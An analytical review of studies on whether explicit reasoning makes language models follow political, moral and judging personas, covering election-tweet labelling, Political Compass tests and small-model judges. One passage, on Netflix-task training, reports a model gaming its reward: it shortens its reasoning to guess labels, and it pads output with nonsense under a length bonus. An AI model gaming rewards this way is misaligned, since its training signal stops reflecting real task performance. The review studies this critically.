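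The researchers also treated the models' answers differently, discarding R1's close splits but counting all of V3's answers as valid. They don't say how they obtained V3's answers. Based on the earlier estimate, discarding the splits had far too small an effect to explain the gap between R1 and V3. It could explain the much smaller difference between R1 and o4-mini, so R1's slightly higher score is weak evidence of a real difference between those two models.

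Another limit is that all 297 tweets come from one American election, where a person's party is unusually helpful for predicting what will offend them. The effect could be much smaller for workplace insults or film reviews. Yes-or-no labels also miss cases where the persona changes how offensive a tweet seems without changing the label.

The researchers did not compare the models' labels with human ones. The collection identifies its annotators only by anonymous numbers, so their labels couldn't have shown whether R1's far-right persona judges text as far-right readers do. The experiment measures only how much a persona changes a model's labels, and R1 might be reproducing real political differences or exaggerated stereotypes of them.

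### Other tests with political personas

There appears to be no published replication of this experiment on models from 2026. The closest related tests appeared that year but used models from 2025. R1 and o4-mini date from January and April 2025, and the size of the gap may not carry over to their successors. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in the strongest current models, so a replication on them could only compare different amounts of reasoning.

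Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite ordering of models. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and one non-reasoning model, Mistral-Medium. Each model labelled 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal for a left-wing, a right-wing and a centrist persona. The personas disagreed on 26.2% of posts in GPT-OSS-120B, 49.6% in Mistral-Medium and 56.4% in Qwen3-32B.

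Some of this disagreement is instability. The study's three age personas provide a rough baseline, because there are also three political personas and a person's age should usually matter less than their politics to whether they find a post hateful. The age personas disagreed on 17.6% of posts in GPT-OSS-120B, 17.8% in Mistral-Medium and 45.6% in Qwen3-32B. Compared with this baseline, politics added about 9 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, 32 in Mistral-Medium and 11 in Qwen3-32B. By this measure, Mistral-Medium, the model without reasoning training, was clearly the most sensitive to politics.

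Mistral-Medium wrote some reasoning, but probably too late to affect its labels. The prompt told every model to write out its reasoning first. Because Mistral-Medium had no special format for reasoning, the researchers added a "reasoning" field to its answer, but their template put this field after the label. If the model followed that order and wrote nothing beforehand, it chose each label before explaining it. With a left-wing persona, it nevertheless labeled 53% of the posts hate speech, compared with 32% with a right-wing persona. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 52% and 46%.

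This shows that reasoning models aren't always highly sensitive to a persona. It doesn't show that reasoning reduces sensitivity, since the three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The personas were also much less detailed than Pihulski and Kocoń's profiles, with a single attribute such as "right-wing". Reasoning may help more when the profile contains details for the model to reason about, but neither study varied the amount of detail.

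The traces from Yang and colleagues' study can make the effect of a persona look clearer than it is. One post remarked that white South Africans "still manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes". GPT-OSS-120B labelled it offensive for the left-wing persona, after reasoning that such a reader is probably sensitive to racism, and normal for the right-wing one. But for the persona of a person with no formal education, the model labelled another post, "antifa are the real nazis man", as "offensive" in one run and "hate speech" in another. Different labels for two personas could therefore reflect variation between runs, and one needs repeated runs for each persona to tell.

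*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger challenge to the word "crucial". The researchers gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. In the main experiment, the models wrote nothing before answering. The researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to the four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", directly after the prompt.

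To check that the wording was not responsible for the results, the researchers sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, persona description and other features for each persona, and repeated them at three levels of numerical precision. They then calculated the share of cases in which the model's most probable answer pointed in the direction the persona called for, which would be exactly 0.50 by chance.

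Without written reasoning, Gemma 3 27B chose the left-wing direction on 84% of the economic statements when given a left-wing libertarian persona and the right-wing direction on 85% when given a right-wing libertarian persona. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 79% and 76%. Changing the persona reversed most of both models' answers, so a model can respond strongly to political personas without explicit reasoning.

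A difference in tasks may reconcile the two studies. A persona's opinion on a statement about taxes or markets follows almost directly from the label "left-wing". To judge a tweet, the model has to work out whom the tweet attacks and how the persona feels about that target, so there are more steps where reasoning can help. Debevc and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they used the same direct method to detect hate speech in 13,320 posts, the persona's effect was modest compared with the effects of model size and of which group the post targeted. The persona barely changed V3's judgments, which could be an extreme case of the same pattern, but nobody has tested V3 on both tasks.

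When answering the questionnaire as an authoritarian left-winger, Gemma 3 27B moved in the requested direction on 89% of the economic statements but only 53% of the social ones, and none of the other seven models did better than chance on the social axis. The models followed the "left" part of the persona and largely ignored the "authoritarian" part. Debevc and colleagues don't claim to know whether the cause is safety training, the rarity of such views in the training text or something else. Pihulski and Kocoń's four personas could not have revealed this failure because they range only from far right to progressive, which doesn't separate the two axes. A model tested on such personas could appear sensitive to politics in general while responding only to familiar combinations of views.

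Debevc and colleagues also ran the Qwen models in English with thinking on and off. The model first wrote a free-text response to each statement, then chose the option that matched it. They report that writing or reasoning before choosing systematically shifted the models' positions on the compass. All the personas could have shifted in the same direction, so this need not mean that they moved further apart. The model wrote a response even with thinking off, so the comparison is between two amounts of text rather than between reasoning and an immediate answer.

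### Which parts of a persona move judgments most

Sensitivity to a persona may be easier to find with political personas, because models seem to respond to politics more than to most other traits. In Yang and colleagues' study, agreement between personas was lowest for politics in both Mistral-Medium and GPT-OSS-120B, and politics tied with education for the lowest in Qwen3-32B.

Moral dilemmas show a similar pattern. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) selected 131 disputes between friends, relatives and partners that had divided human annotators. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B-A22B rated each one from 1 (the poster was clearly to blame) to 5 (the others clearly were).

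Each model answered under 500 personas, drawn at random from about 10,000 combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers varied all the traits at once so they could estimate each one's effect across many different personas. Political ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent influence. Age and country had less influence, although both had statistically significant effects on GPT-4o's ratings, while social class did not. Left-wing libertarian personas blamed the author least, and right-wing authoritarian personas most. High openness and agreeableness were associated with less blame, and high conscientiousness with more.

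Liu and colleagues suggest that subjective attributes such as ideology matter more than objective ones such as age. A simpler explanation may be that "authoritarian" and "agreeable" describe how someone judges other people, whereas the model has to infer this from "aged 40". The hints in Pihulski and Kocoń's profiles raise the same problem. The more a persona's description contains the judgment, the less a large change in the model's answers reveals about its understanding of such people.

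In a smaller test with 100 personas, Liu and colleagues told the models to imagine being one of the people in the dispute. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the opponent, a difference of about one and a half points on the five-point scale, and Llama's difference was about as large. Reversing the order of the two options moved Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05 but changed GPT-4o's by only 0.13. An ideology effect of a few tenths of a point could therefore be convincing in GPT-4o but hard to distinguish from an effect of option order in Llama. The study did not compare answers with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning would strengthen the influence of ideology or of the weaker traits.

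## What happens in small models

Small models, those with at most 14 billion parameters, suit this question because experimenters can still turn reasoning off completely in many of them. Alibaba's Qwen3 family is a common choice. The largest Qwen3 models learned their thinking and non-thinking modes from examples of both. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), those with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters instead got both modes through distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. A small Qwen3 model might therefore produce reasoning like a much larger model's without having learned as much about, say, how a Polish centrist would see an American election.

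### Qwen3-8B and the election tweets

Qwen3-8B was the only small reasoning model in Pihulski and Kocoń's study. It separated the political personas better than the four non-reasoning models they classed as small. The last two columns below are averages of the published correlations, so a lower number means the labels changed more.

| Model | Reasoning | IGD (higher is better) | CLC (lower is better) | Only the persona changes | Only the language changes |
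|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 32.23 | 22.20 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 8.09 | 12.32 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 4.77 | 33.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 3.46 | 28.29 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 1.37 | 65.64 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Qwen3-8B's labels depended more on the persona's politics than on the language of the prompt. But in Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Mistral, translating the tweet and changing the persona's nationality to match altered the labels more, on average, than changing the persona's politics did, though only slightly more in Gemma.

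A low correlation between a model's labels for different personas doesn't necessarily mean the model is sensitive to persona. Mistral's labels for different personas correlate at only 0.40, lower than Qwen3-8B's, but its labels for the same persona in different languages correlate even less, at 0.26. Its labels seem to change with almost any change in the prompt.

Most of Qwen3-8B's score comes from the far-right persona. That persona's labels correlate at only 0.25 to 0.30 with those of the other three, which correlate with one another at 0.54 to 0.74. Even the far-right and progressive labels, which were opposed in R1, correlate at 0.25 in Qwen3-8B. The far-right persona is also the least stable across languages. Labels from its English and Russian versions correlate at 0.28, no higher than the correlation between the far-right and moderate conservative personas. The far-right labels may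 differ from the others because the model represents such a reader's judgments distinctly, or just because its labels for that persona are noisy.

How well Qwen3-8B separated the personas also depended heavily on the language. The correlation between the far-right and progressive personas was −0.07 in English, 0.30 in Polish and 0.47 in Russian, compared with −0.37, −0.32 and −0.27 for R1. Qwen3-8B reasoned in English for 62.8% of prompts, in Russian for 33.0% and in Polish for 4.2%. Since a third of the prompts were in each language, it probably reasoned in Russian about nearly all the Russian ones, and it may be worse at American politics in Russian. But it reasoned mostly in English about the Polish prompts and still separated the personas less than it did for the English ones. The persona's nationality also changed with the language, so a smaller gap could even be correct, because a far-right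 Russian has less reason than a far-right American to side with the Republicans.

Reasoning left Qwen3-8B's answers less consistent than those of the large reasoning models. Pihulski and Kocoń dropped 22.6% of its items as 3–2 splits, compared with 9.3% for R1 and o4-mini. Even if each answer were a coin toss, five answers would split 3–2 only five-eighths of the time, so Qwen3-8B's answers must have been unstable on at least about 36% of the items, compared with 15% for R1.

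These exclusions make Qwen3-8B's lead look larger than it is. If the uncertain tweets differed between personas, up to 40% of the tweets are missing from a typical comparison of two personas. Restoring them with random labels would shrink the correlations by about 40% and lower the IGD from 32 to about 12, not far above GPT-4.1-mini's 8. That estimate is pessimistic, because the model probably favored one label for many of those tweets. The comparison between persona and language is more reliable, since random labels would weaken both correlations in roughly the same proportion.

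Qwen3-8B's Cross-Language Consistency was also much worse than that of R1 (3.92) or o4-mini (4.85). Pihulski and Kocoń describe Qwen3-8B's gains as modest, which seems fair. Those gains might come from model size rather than reasoning, because the nearest comparison, Qwen3-4B, is half the size.

### Sensitivity by model size

Size alone affects how strongly these two models respond to politics. The table shows the share of economic statements on which each of the smaller models leaned left under two personas. The results come from Debevc and colleagues' main experiment with the Political Compass questionnaire, in which no model wrote any reasoning.

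| Model | Left-wing libertarian | Right-wing libertarian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 47% | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 38% | 36 |

The persona's effect was twice as large in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen3-4B, although neither model reasoned. So some of the gap between them in the tweet study probably comes from size. How much is unclear, because judging a tweet is a different task from agreeing with a statement about taxes.

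The persona had no effect on Gemma 3 1B's answers. The model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" about 80% of the time, but those answers leaned left as often as right, so its average position looked moderate, near the centre of the compass, whatever the persona. A model this weak may fail to follow the persona only because it can't do the task.

Larger models may be less affected by a persona on tasks with right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They raised or suppressed the activity of neurons associated with personality traits such as openness and extraversion, rather than describing a person in the prompt, and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. On school mathematics and a set of hard reasoning problems, the effect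 was largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. On a test of following instructions, it was large at every size.

The rise up to 7 billion parameters is partly an artefact. The smallest model solved only 14% of the mathematics problems, so no personality could lower its score by more than 14 points. The fall at 14 billion is more informative, because that model solved 90% and its score had the most room to drop.

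It is less clear that the trait itself caused the changes. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personalities improved instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average, and worsened performance on the reasoning problems. The ten include both the high and the low version of each trait, so much of the effect must come from altering the neurons, regardless of the trait.

Together, the two studies suggest that larger models respond more than smaller ones to a persona on matters of opinion, and less on other questions. That pattern is desirable, but the evidence for it is thin because the studies used different models and very different kinds of persona. Neither study compared how sensitive a model is to a persona when it reasons first and when it answers immediately.

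### Judging personas on questions with known answers

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and tested 16 small models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of other models' work. Two "student" models each answered 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The judge saw each question, the reference solution and the student's response, then said whether the student was correct. Each judge configuration produced 64,824 verdicts, which the researchers could score because a program had determined the right ones.

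Except for three models, each judge ran under two token limits. The 10-token limit left room only for a one-word verdict, while under the 8,192-token limit the prompt asked the judge to explain its reasoning first. The three exceptions always reason and would have used up 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so they ran only under the higher limit.

Reasoning had mixed effects on the accuracy of the other 13 judges. In mathematics, eight were more accurate with the quick verdict, perhaps because comparing a number with the reference takes little thought. On the common-sense questions, eight were more accurate with reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one set of pronoun puzzles from 71% to 95%.

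The researchers then gave five of the judges six personas, one at a time, in the system message. The "Strict" persona was a highly critical academic reviewer, and the "Lenient" persona was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The others were an industry professional, an evaluator of logic, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness.

These personas describe how to judge rather than someone's politics or background, and being sensitive to them makes a judge worse at this task. If the reference answer is 42 and the student wrote 42, the student is correct whether a strict reviewer or a kind teacher is marking, so a verdict that changes with the persona must be wrong for at least one of them. With the offensive tweet, by contrast, a change of verdict could be what the user asked for.

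Laddha and colleagues measured the effect as the gap between a judge's accuracy under its best persona and under its worst, in percentage points.

| Judge | Parameters | Type of reasoning | Gap at 10 tokens | Gap at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Prompted | 1.06 | 11.74 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | Prompted | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | Thinking mode | 0.08 | 0.49 |
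| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Prompted | 10.49 | 6.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Thinking mode | 1.39 | 0.30 |

They conclude that extended reasoning "can amplify" sensitivity to a persona, citing the two Phi models. This is correct, but it isn't a general rule, because the gap widened in three judges and narrowed in two. Size doesn't explain the split, since Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B are almost equally large and their gaps moved in opposite directions.

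The gap depends only on the two most extreme personas, so it hides that reasoning made Meta's LLaMA less sensitive to the Lenient persona but more sensitive to the Strict one. With a quick verdict, the Lenient persona lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because the model began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible working. With reasoning, it lowered accuracy by only about two and a half points. The Strict persona had almost no effect on accuracy with a quick verdict but lowered it by more than five points with reasoning. Without the Lenient persona, reasoning would have widened LLaMA's gap from 1.6 to 6.2 points instead of shrinking it.

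Phi-4-mini's wide gap also comes mainly from the Strict persona, which reduced its accuracy with reasoning from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the model second-guessing correct answers, which it can't do in a one-word verdict. They suggest that every extra token of reasoning is another chance for the persona to influence the model. This is plausible, and reasoning could help a model judge a tweet as a far-right reader would in the same way. But a model can also use its reasoning to restate the prompt's instruction that only the final answer counts. Something like this may have happened with Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with reasoning stayed within 0.3 points across all six personas.

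The type of reasoning might matter too. Both Qwen3 judges used their built-in thinking mode, and with reasoning they had the smallest gaps of the five. The LLaMA and Phi judges had no such mode and only followed the instruction to explain themselves. Two models from one family are too few to settle this, and Qwen3-14B was already the steadiest judge without reasoning. Part of its small increase could be due to chance, because the Qwen3 models answered with some randomness in thinking mode and none in the quick condition.

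Two features of the measure could make the judges look less sensitive to personas than they were. A persona might correct some wrong verdicts and reverse as many right ones, which would leave accuracy unchanged. The gap also compares personas only with each other, not with the no-persona condition, so it misses any effect they all share. When Qwen3-4B gave a quick verdict, all six personas made it more accurate, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, even though their instructions were quite different. Some of that improvement probably came from simply having a system message.

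Laddha and colleagues think the steadiest judges have a stable standard of correctness that a persona can't change. These judges may instead be insensitive to personas in general. Qwen3-4B barely responded to political personas in the tweet study either, where it should have. An ideal model would follow the persona on the tweets and ignore it on the mathematics. No one seems to have tested the same small model on both kinds of task with reasoning on and off.

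### Thinking mode in the smallest Qwen3 judges

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three Qwen3 models as judges with thinking on and off. Each judge chose the better of two chatbot responses to a request, and the researchers knew the correct choice in advance. They showed every pair in both orders, so a judge that guesses would score 50%. The table gives accuracy with thinking off and then on.

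| Model | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

In Jayarao and colleagues' study, thinking added about ten points on average at each model size, far more than the quarter of a point that Qwen3-4B gained overall in Laddha and colleagues' study. This is probably because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges a reference solution, while Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to decide which response was better without one. Judging tweets is closer to Jayarao and colleagues' task in this respect, since a tweet has no reference solution.

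Thinking did not usefully improve the smallest model's results on its two weakest categories, difficult chat and safety. It still scored at or below chance on both, and in 7% of the difficult cases it failed to give a verdict in the required form. Reasoning apparently helps only when a model already has some of the underlying ability. A persona test on a model this small could therefore show no effect of reasoning for reasons unrelated to personas.

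Jayarao and colleagues also tested how easily irrelevant information sways Qwen3-4B. They added a sentence to the prompt, for example that one of the two responses came from a member of some demographic group or that 90% of people preferred it, and measured how often the model kept its verdict. These sentences describe the case being judged rather than give the model a persona.

| Added information | Thinking off | Thinking on |
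|---|---|---|
| Author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Author named as ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Author volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Jayarao and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking makes a judge less biased, but their results suggest that it makes the judge less sensitive to irrelevant details in general. With thinking off, a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, which they included as a meaningless distraction, changed 10.8% of verdicts, and a sentence about the author's demographic group changed 12.2%. With thinking on, the figures were 6.2% and 6.8%. The demographic information therefore had little effect of its own in either mode. On difficult chat, however, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off.

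The greater steadiness still matters for persona experiments. If thinking halves the number of verdicts that change for no good reason, the changes that remain when the persona changes are easier to attribute to the persona. The total number of changed labels could then fall even as the model uses the persona better. Qwen3-8B gave many split answers in the tweet study, which suggests that thinking doesn't make judgments steadier on every task, though nobody knows how steady the model would have been with thinking off.

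### One small model, thinking on and off, under an opinion persona

No published experiment appears to have given one small model a set of opinion personas and measured how far apart the personas' answers are with thinking on and with thinking off, where "off" means the model answers immediately. Debevc and colleagues came closest when they compared Qwen's two modes, but in both modes the model wrote out a response before choosing an option. Kinzinger and Hartmann also switched thinking on and off, but they measured how well the answers matched those of real survey participants.

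Results on related tasks don't clearly show what such an experiment would find. *MIRROR* (2026) had two Qwen3 models write texts in the style of particular users. Thinking raised the word overlap with the users' own texts from 0.27 to 0.29 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.32 in the 4-billion-parameter model. *PerSo* (2026) tested how well models infer what people think and feel during attempts at persuasion. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-4B's score for identifying beliefs fell slightly, from 66.0% to 63.5%, and two much larger Qwen3.5 models also got worse. The researchers suggest that people tend to state their beliefs openly, so extra reasoning only complicates matters. If they are right, thinking may do little for a persona like Linda Carter, whose profile already states what she objects to, and more for one described only as a "moderate conservative".

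The missing experiment is to run Qwen3-8B on the same 3,564 prompts with thinking off. This would take a small part of the roughly 17 hours on single graphics processors that Pihulski and Kocoń needed for their study.

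## Whether longer or more varied reasoning helps

Switching reasoning on and off is a crude test because models can reason very differently. One might write a single line about the persona, while another considers several ways the person could read the tweet. If explicit reasoning makes a model follow a persona, longer or more varied reasoning might make it follow the persona more closely.

### A persona's path through a trace

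A trace that uses the persona needs four steps: restating who the reader is, inferring what that person values, applying those values to the text and choosing a label. Here is a short invented trace for Linda Carter and the tweet about Democrats terrorizing old folks: "Linda is a moderate conservative who values civility. She dislikes name-calling, even from her own side. This tweet calls Democrats disgusting. She would label it offensive." Published traces and related experiments suggest how each step can go wrong.

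The o4-mini summaries that Pihulski and Kocoń quote begin with "The person", so they at least mention the persona. Over a longer trace, a model's reasoning can stop suiting the character. *Thinking in Character* (2025) calls a problem of this kind "style drift" and trains a role-playing model to avoid it. GPT-4o rated the new method's traces highest for relevance to the role. But these ratings only describe how a trace reads, and a trace can sound like the character and still end in the label the model would have given for any persona.

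The second step adds something the prompt left out. In Yang and colleagues' hate-speech study, for example, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that a left-wing reader would probably be sensitive to racism. At this step, a model can rely too heavily on one trait. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from participants in the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona. The trait closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When the researchers withheld the most influential trait, the second most influential dominated instead on 13 of the 15 questions. If this also happens with tweets, "values civility" alone could determine most of Linda Carter's labels, regardless of her view of Democrats.

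A persona is harder to apply when it includes little information relevant to the text. When GPT-OSS-120B was given the persona of a person with no formal education, it gave the post about antifa two different labels in two runs. Someone's level of education isn't enough to determine their opinion of antifa, so the model has to infer that opinion and may infer a different one each time.

The model's label may be fixed before it writes any reasoning, even though the last step appears only to record the result of that reasoning.

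### R1's long traces and o4-mini's short summaries

Pihulski and Kocoń conclude that the depth and variability of reasoning, not just its presence, are essential for simulating how a particular person understands a text. They base this on a contrast between the two large reasoning models they tested. R1 often explored several hypothetical scenarios before choosing a label, while OpenAI's o4-mini gave brief conclusions that followed a template, such as "would likely label this as". The paper describes R1's traces but doesn't print one in full.

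The comparison is between R1's actual reasoning and summaries from o4-mini, whose full reasoning OpenAI keeps hidden. Two very different chains of thought could produce the same formulaic summary. The researchers also retrieved summaries for only 253 of o4-mini's 17,820 responses (1.4%).

The results don't fit the conclusion very well either. o4-mini's IGD was nearly as high as R1's, but if deep reasoning were essential and o4-mini lacked it, o4-mini should have separated the personas about as poorly as DeepSeek-V3. Either o4-mini reasons more deeply than its summaries suggest, or a model can separate the personas without R1's kind of reasoning.

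However, IGD understates R1's lead. Labels from the far-right and progressive personas had an average correlation of −0.31 in R1 and −0.09 in o4-mini. For the moderate conservative and progressive personas, the averages were 0.35 in R1 and 0.59 in o4-mini. R1 therefore separated these personas more, possibly because of richer reasoning, but the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than how they reason.

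If "variability" refers instead to differences between runs, the two models were similar, with almost the same number of 3–2 splits. Considering several readings in one trace might even make a model more consistent between runs, because each run would weigh the same alternatives instead of following the first one it generated. A better test would use R1 alone, cutting each trace after the first scenario, asking for a label, and checking whether the personas' labels became more alike.

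### More reasoning on Netflix's guidelines

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning more directly in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, although most of their experiments used no persona. They used four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix. In two, the model judged whether a user's query or a generated response complied with sensitivity guidelines. In the other two, it judged whether a response or a recommended title suited the query. Human annotators' labels served as the correct answers.

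The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect score. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The paper does not name the two commercial models.

| Task | General model, direct answer | General model, explicit reasoning | Reasoning model, low effort | Reasoning model, high effort |
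|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of query | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.895 | 0.874 |
| Sensitivity of response | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| Quality of response text | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.863 |
| Suitability of title | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Higher effort lowered the reasoning model's score by about two points on two tasks, raised it by 1.6 on another and made no real difference on the fourth. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.01, so the drops are probably real but small. Dong and colleagues write that reasoning "actively" degrades such judgments. That seems too strong for the general model, which lost at most 1.6 points from explicit reasoning and gained slightly on one task.

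The researchers also tried more varied reasoning on the response-sensitivity task by taking the majority label from eight answers. This raised the reasoning model's score to 0.615 at low effort and 0.623 at high effort, but lowered the general model's score with explicit reasoning to 0.574. The score for direct answers improved most, from 0.622 to 0.690. This is odd because the majority of eight direct answers should nearly always match the model's most probable label. Something other than variety, perhaps how they broke ties, may have affected these figures.

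Dong and colleagues identify two failures. In the first, which they call "reasoning mismatch", a model applies habits from mathematics to questions about human judgment. Their evidence comes from two small models. Mistral 7B, which is weaker at mathematics, improved with reasoning on all four tasks, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. Qwen2.5 7B, which is stronger, improved by more than five points on two tasks and got worse on the other two. The explanation is plausible, but Mistral also had the lower score without reasoning on every task, so it had more room to improve.

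The second failure, "reasoning collapse", appeared after further training that rewarded only correct labels. On the query task, Qwen's responses shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749, almost exactly its score without reasoning. The model had apparently learned to guess quickly because this earned the reward as easily as reasoning at length.

To prevent this, the researchers tried three ways of rewarding length. A bonus that grew without limit led Qwen to write nonsense until it reached the maximum of 8,192 tokens, and its score fell to 0.210. A penalty for writing fewer than 1,000 tokens produced coherent filler and a score of 0.760. The third version paid a bonus only when the label was correct:

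- Correct label, fewer than 1,000 tokens: reward = 1 + 0.0002 × *L*
- Correct label, 1,000 tokens or more: reward = 1
- Wrong label: reward = 0

Here *L* is the number of tokens, so a correct response just under the limit earned almost 1.2. Qwen's responses grew to about 980 tokens and its score rose to 0.851. With the penalty, it had written about 990 tokens and scored nine points lower, so length alone can't explain the improvement. There is no comparison with a Qwen model trained on the same labels to answer directly. Dong and colleagues mention that the model without reasoning improved faster during training, so the extra reasoning may not have been necessary for such a high score.

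The paper's title includes "dynamic reasoning routing", but nothing in the system they built decides when to reason. The reward encourages long reasoning on every item, and their practical advice is to treat reasoning as a setting to adjust for each task. They only propose a router, in which a model would first learn to reason as many different personas and then learn, through reinforcement learning, to pick the best one for each query. This would let the model choose how to reason, but not whether to. It would also be unsuitable for a prompt that already specifies a persona, since a far-right reader's verdict shouldn't come from whichever persona best predicts the judgments of Netflix's annotators.

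### The effect of 1,500 reasoning personas

To build the router, Dong and colleagues first had the general model write a short trace and a label as each of 1,500 personas from a public role-playing dataset. On one of the two sensitivity tasks, scores ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On the title task, they ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65, with most near 0.45.

The researchers interpret the spread as evidence that the style of reasoning strongly affects accuracy. The personas clearly changed many labels, but every persona reasoned before answering. Without a run in which the same personas answered directly, nobody can tell whether the reasoning increased their influence. Some personas may also have scored badly just because they were very strict or very lenient. For example, if "yes" and "no" were equally common, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.33.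 Part of the best persona's lead is probably luck, since the highest of 1,500 scores on one set of items is likely to fall on a new set.

It is unclear whether the best persona helped on the sensitivity task, because the paper doesn't specify whether its score of 0.792 is for queries or responses. With explicit reasoning and no persona, the same model scored 0.887 on queries and 0.619 on responses, so 0.792 could be a large loss or a large gain. On the title task, a typical persona did worse than no persona, which scored 0.520. One would expect this when the correct labels come from annotators applying a shared guideline. The scores measure how well the model's judgments under each persona agreed with those annotators, not whether the model judged as such a person would.

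### How unstable reasoning can look like persona sensitivity

More reasoning can also make a model's answers less repeatable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues had models rate 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. The abstract reports 25 models and the methods section 29, but the comparison of reasoning included only 13, from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude families.

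The researchers asked about one statement at a time and kept the earlier answers in the conversation. They repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders, or 70 for Claude, and calculated how much each statement's rating varied. Ratings varied more at higher reasoning effort in GPT-OSS, and more with reasoning than without it in the other model families. Every model had the same "assistant" persona throughout, so a change of persona can't explain the variation. Some of it may come from the order of the statements, but the models also sampled their answers with some randomness, and the study didn't separate the two effects.

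With reasoning, the models usually became more certain of each rating while their ratings became less consistent. Tosato and colleagues measured certainty by perplexity, which is 1/*p* for an answer with probability *p*. Perplexity fell with reasoning in GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

The two findings are compatible, because reasoning can move the randomness from the answer into the text before it. Suppose a model without reasoning gives "offensive" a probability of 0.5. With reasoning, it writes one of two equally likely traces, one making "offensive" certain and the other making "not offensive" certain. The overall probability of "offensive" is still 0.5, so a second run may produce a different label even though each trace makes its label certain.

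If an experimenter runs each persona only once, this instability can pass for persona sensitivity. Let *a* be the probability of "offensive" under the far-right persona and *b* the probability under the progressive one. The labels from two single runs, one for each persona, differ with probability

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*).

Two runs of the same persona can differ as well. Averaged over the two personas, the probability of this is

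*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (*a* − *b*)², which is zero when the persona has no effect. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.7, the labels differ 54% of the time, but they would differ 45% of the time with no change of persona, so only nine percentage points are due to the persona. In the worst case, reasoning moves both probabilities from 0 to 0.5, and the share of changed labels rises from 0% to 50% even though the persona still has no effect.

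This kind of noise does not explain R1's behavior on the election tweets well, because its labels for a given persona were more consistent across languages than V3's. On the questionnaires, the DeepSeek model that reasoned was less stable than the one that did not. Taking a majority of five answers and dropping the close splits probably removed much of the noise from R1's tweet labels. The detailed profiles may also have helped, since personas can change how stable a model is. In another part of their study, Tosato and colleagues found that models' ratings varied less when they answered as a Buddhist monk than as the assistant, and more when they answered as a person with schizophrenia. Experimenters should therefore repeat the runs for each persona to measure its noise separately.

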